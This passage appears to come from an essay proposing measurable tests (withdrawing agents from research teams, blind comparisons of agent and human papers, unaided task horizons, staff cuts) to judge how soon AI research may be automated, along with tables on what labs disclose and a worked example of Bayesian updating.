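Access is the practical obstacle. Even at Anthropic, METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic has separately promised to host embedded outside evaluators, according to a statement from Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. These evaluators could repeat the measurement every few months. The main confounder is a one-off gain, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which can look like a lasting acceleration for a year or more.

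The exponent of 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula is uncertain, but a lab could estimate it by randomly giving some researchers twice as many chips as others. If those with more chips find 1.37 times as many useful improvements, the exponent is log₂(1.37) ≈ 0.45. If they find 1.8 times as many, it is about 0.85, and even a very large supply of AI researchers would add little without more chips.

A lab could take a sample of changes that helped small models and see how many also help a large one. If most do, agents can make progress with small experiments, and the shortage of chips matters less. The lab could also train the same model design on datasets from different years to measure how much past progress came from better data. If a large share did, that would support Reed's view that an isolated lab would soon run short of useful practice material. Outsiders could run small versions of both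 experiments, but only a few companies have enough chips to test the largest models.

Public records allow a rougher check that doesn't require any lab's permission. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A faster rate of discovery would show that AI is useful to researchers, but not that it can replace them.

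### Removing the agents or the people

A lab could measure uplift properly by choosing research teams at random and taking away their agents for three months. Outside experts would then compare the teams' results without knowing which had kept their agents. In METR's second trial, developers kept tasks they didn't want to do by hand out of the trial. This design would prevent that, because a team would lose its agents for all of its work.

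METR's account of Anthropic is right only if uplift there is between about 2.3 and 4.7, depending on the growth of R&D compute. If the short-timeline view is right, teams with agents should therefore achieve at least 3 times as much as teams without them, and that ratio should grow when the lab repeats the trial. A ratio below 1.5 would favor the long-timeline view and cast doubt on METR's explanation of the acceleration.

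Twenty teams might be enough. Suppose results typically vary between similar teams by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural log scale), and ten teams lose their agents:

- standard error of the difference: 0.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.22
- 95% margin: a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.22) ≈ 1.5

A measured uplift of 3 would then mean a true uplift of roughly 2 to 4.6, which excludes 1.5. If uplift really is 3, a lab that removes agents from a tenth of its teams loses about 7% of a quarter's research, which is bearable.

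The main confounder is that people get out of practice. A team that has used agents for a year may also have a codebase that nobody on it fully understands, so losing the agents would hurt it more than never having had them. An adjustment period before the count begins would help. The teams without agents should also receive the chips that their agents would have used, because researchers seem to find other uses for chips quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the Astra models' chip use fell by 59% in a week in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models used about 85% of the chips this freed.

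The closest existing proposal is Chan and colleagues' trial comparing human-only, mixed and AI-only teams. The AI-only teams would be the most informative, because if they matched the mixed teams on whole projects, people would be adding little.

A lab could also test this by cutting its research staff. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving all research labour slows software progress by 32% (0.5^0.55 ≈ 0.68). If a lab halved its research staff for six months, kept the same supply of chips, and slowed by less than 10%, agents would have to be doing much of the work independently. Forecasters with short timelines should expect that result in 2027 or soon after. Those with long timelines should expect progress to slow by about a third or more, since fewer people would be left to direct the agents.

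Few labs would send half their researchers home as an experiment, but one might cut staff for other reasons. The result would be easy to misread, because managers tend to keep their best people, and projects can run for weeks on decisions made by people who have since left. Chan and colleagues would count only researchers, not lawyers, salespeople or staff who build products from existing models.

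Rising headcount would be much weaker evidence, because economic research that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that human labour becomes more valuable just before full automation. Cuts to junior posts are also ambiguous. The Information reported that human internships were likely to be scarce at OpenAI, but interns do the most clearly defined research tasks, and supervising them takes senior researchers' time.

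The daily work of the remaining researchers would be more revealing. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work that agents can't do. If researchers hand the monitoring of training runs to agents and a year later spend most of their time on tasks that didn't exist before, full automation is probably further away than the old task list implied, even if progress is very fast.

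### Whole projects and everyday requests

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues could become a decisive test with a few changes. Human teams and agents would work on the same forty unpublished questions with equal computing budgets, and nobody would help the agents once they started. An editor would put all the papers into a common style. Experts would then compare the two papers on each question without knowing which came from the agents, and another team would try to reproduce the results.

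If agents are about to replace researchers, the experts should prefer the agents' paper at least half the time by the end of 2027. With forty questions, agents are very unlikely to pass by luck. If they produced the better paper only a quarter of the time, they would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 20 or more. With only two questions, they would win both about 6% of the time.

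People who expect long timelines predict that agents will do competent engineering but draw poor conclusions, as in the original study. If agents still win fewer than 10% of the comparisons at the end of 2027, after another year of large gains on benchmarks, that would be strong evidence that research judgement improves much more slowly than coding.

Universities could run a small version of this test. Toner and colleagues explain that a realistic version is harder because it would need a lab's own code, data and records of past experiments, which are secret, and public substitutes may already be in the models' training data. The choice of questions is the main confounder because questions with a clear score favor the agents, so people who disagree about timelines should choose them together.

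A lab could use its researchers' everyday requests to test whether agents can manage without supervision. It would measure the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time *with no human intervention*. OpenAI could publish this soon, since it already estimates each task's length, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. METR or another outside group could check a random sample of those estimates.

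If the short-timeline view is right, this horizon should grow at least eightfold in a year, which means doubling every four months or faster. Less than a doubling in a year would support the long-timeline view. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing a starting horizon of about 15 minutes. Eightfold yearly growth would raise that to 2 hours after one year and 16 hours after two, so anyone who expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 should predict even faster growth or explain why such a system would do badly on this measure.

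Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the horizon could stay flat while ability rises. To correct for this, a lab could save a random set of this year's requests, keep them out of its training data, and give them to next year's agents. Human colleagues should also attempt some of the requests, to show how many are too vague for anyone to complete. The lab should also limit spending, since an agent that can make fifty attempts will look better than one that can make only one.

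### Paid work outside the labs

The Remote Labor Index is a good starting point for testing agents on work outside the labs. The Center for AI Safety could repeat it every six months with new private projects and human judges. To pass, an agent should have to complete a project for less than the professional's fee, since clients would otherwise have little reason to switch.

The prediction depends on why someone expects short timelines. Anyone who sees automated research as a sign of general capability should expect agents that can run a lab to also complete at least half of these projects without special training. Someone who expects narrow systems to automate AI research need not predict any particular score. If agents fell short of half, forecasts for AI that outperforms experts in every office job would therefore lengthen more than forecasts for automated AI research.

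High scores would be hard to interpret if a lab had bought thousands of examples of the same kinds of work. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI systems need less data to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated. Reed's argument for a long wait would be much weaker if each new generation reached the same standard in an unfamiliar trade with a tenth of the examples the previous one needed, and stronger if the number needed stayed the same through two years of rapid gains in coding.

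| Test | Who could run it | Result that should shorten timelines | Result that should lengthen them | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software acceleration, adjusted for R&D compute | METR or embedded evaluators, at three labs | At least 2 at all three for a year, with no slowdown | Below 1.3 at most of them | One-off gains |
| Random withdrawal of agents from research teams | A lab, with outside judges | Teams with agents achieve at least 3 times as much | Less than 1.5 times as much | Loss of practice without agents |
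| Forty whole projects that experts judge blind | Universities, or a lab with outside judges | Agents win at least half by the end of 2027 | Agents win fewer than 10% | Choice of questions |
| Unaided 80% horizon on real requests | A lab, with an outside audit | Grows at least eightfold in a year | Less than doubles in a year | Researchers delegate harder work |
| Progress with half the research staff | A lab | Loses less than 10% over six months | Loses about a third or more | The best people stay |
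| Unregulated remote projects, for less than the human fee | Center for AI Safety or a similar group | At least 50% success by the end of 2027, without special training | Below 25% | Training on similar projects |

Results between the two thresholds should change people's minds only a little, but mixed results could be very informative. If agents won half of the blind comparisons while labs' adjusted acceleration stayed below 1.3, a shortage of chips would probably be holding research back, and automating research would speed it up less than many people fear. If adjusted acceleration passed 2 but the labs' agents kept losing the comparisons, AI could be speeding up research a great deal without being close to replacing researchers.

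### What the labs publish and withhold

None of the six tests has yet produced a result that both sides would accept, and the labs' published figures cover only parts of the tests. OpenAI has released the most detail on everyday use of agents, including how long they run, how often they succeed and how often humans intervene. Anthropic has published its R&D Automation Index, next-step experiments, figures on code and some of its staff surveys.

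| Data | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' work on real tasks | OpenAI's success and intervention rates by task length | Unaided horizons that an outsider has checked |
| Pace of progress | Summary figures from Anthropic's index | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Computing power | Some changes in OpenAI's use of chips | Each lab's full division of chips between training, experiments and internal agents |
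| Possible limits on further acceleration | METR's conclusion that it saw no significant ones | The analysis behind it |

Compute data matter most for explaining an acceleration, and companies guard them closely. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They suggest that governments confidentially collect data on compute and capital's share, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Those totals would hide differences between labs but could still show whether R&D compute had grown quickly enough to explain faster progress.

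OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Existing law does little to require this. Toner and colleagues found that neither California's transparency law for frontier AI nor the EU's code of practice focuses on signs of automated research. They also warn that strict new rules could backfire, because companies that now talk to officials informally might start sending every answer through their lawyers. As a compromise, they suggest giving the government detailed reports and the public more general ones.

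Agreed thresholds would make secrecy less of a problem. An evaluator could announce that a lab had passed or failed a test without revealing how its training works, and readers would have to trust only that the evaluator had followed a published method. Today the labs publish numbers without saying what would follow from them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observes that neither company it discusses has proposed levels at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits. (Anthropic's factor of two is a threshold for the pace of progress, not for any of these metrics.)

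### One result, two observers

Suppose agents win half of the blind comparisons in 2027. A believer in short timelines initially sees an 80% chance that AI research will be almost fully automated within a few years, and a sceptic sees a 20% chance. Both agree that this result had a 60% chance if the short-timeline view is right and 15% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4.

The sceptic's estimate rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). The believer's estimate rises from 80% (4 to 1) to 94% (16 to 1). The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44.

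But the sceptic may think that writing good papers is much easier than running a lab, and so give agents a 50% chance of passing even if full automation is decades away. The ratio is then 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and her estimate rises only to 23%. This may be reasonable if she chose the 50% before seeing the result, but if she had said 15% beforehand and changed it to 50% afterwards, she would be explaining the evidence away.

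Her answer also affects what she should conclude if the agents fail:

| Observer | Before the test | If the agents pass | If the agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, ratio of 4 for a pass | 80% | 94% | 65% |
| Sceptic, ratio of 4 for a pass | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| Sceptic, ratio of 1.2 for a pass | 20% | 23% | 17% |

A sceptic who says in advance that a pass would mean little can't then count a failure as strong evidence for his view. Likewise, when the believer gives agents a 60% chance of passing if he is right, he accepts that a failure should lower his estimate from 80% to 65%. He should make that change even if he later says that the test was unfair or that the next model will pass it, and he should base his next prediction on the new estimate.
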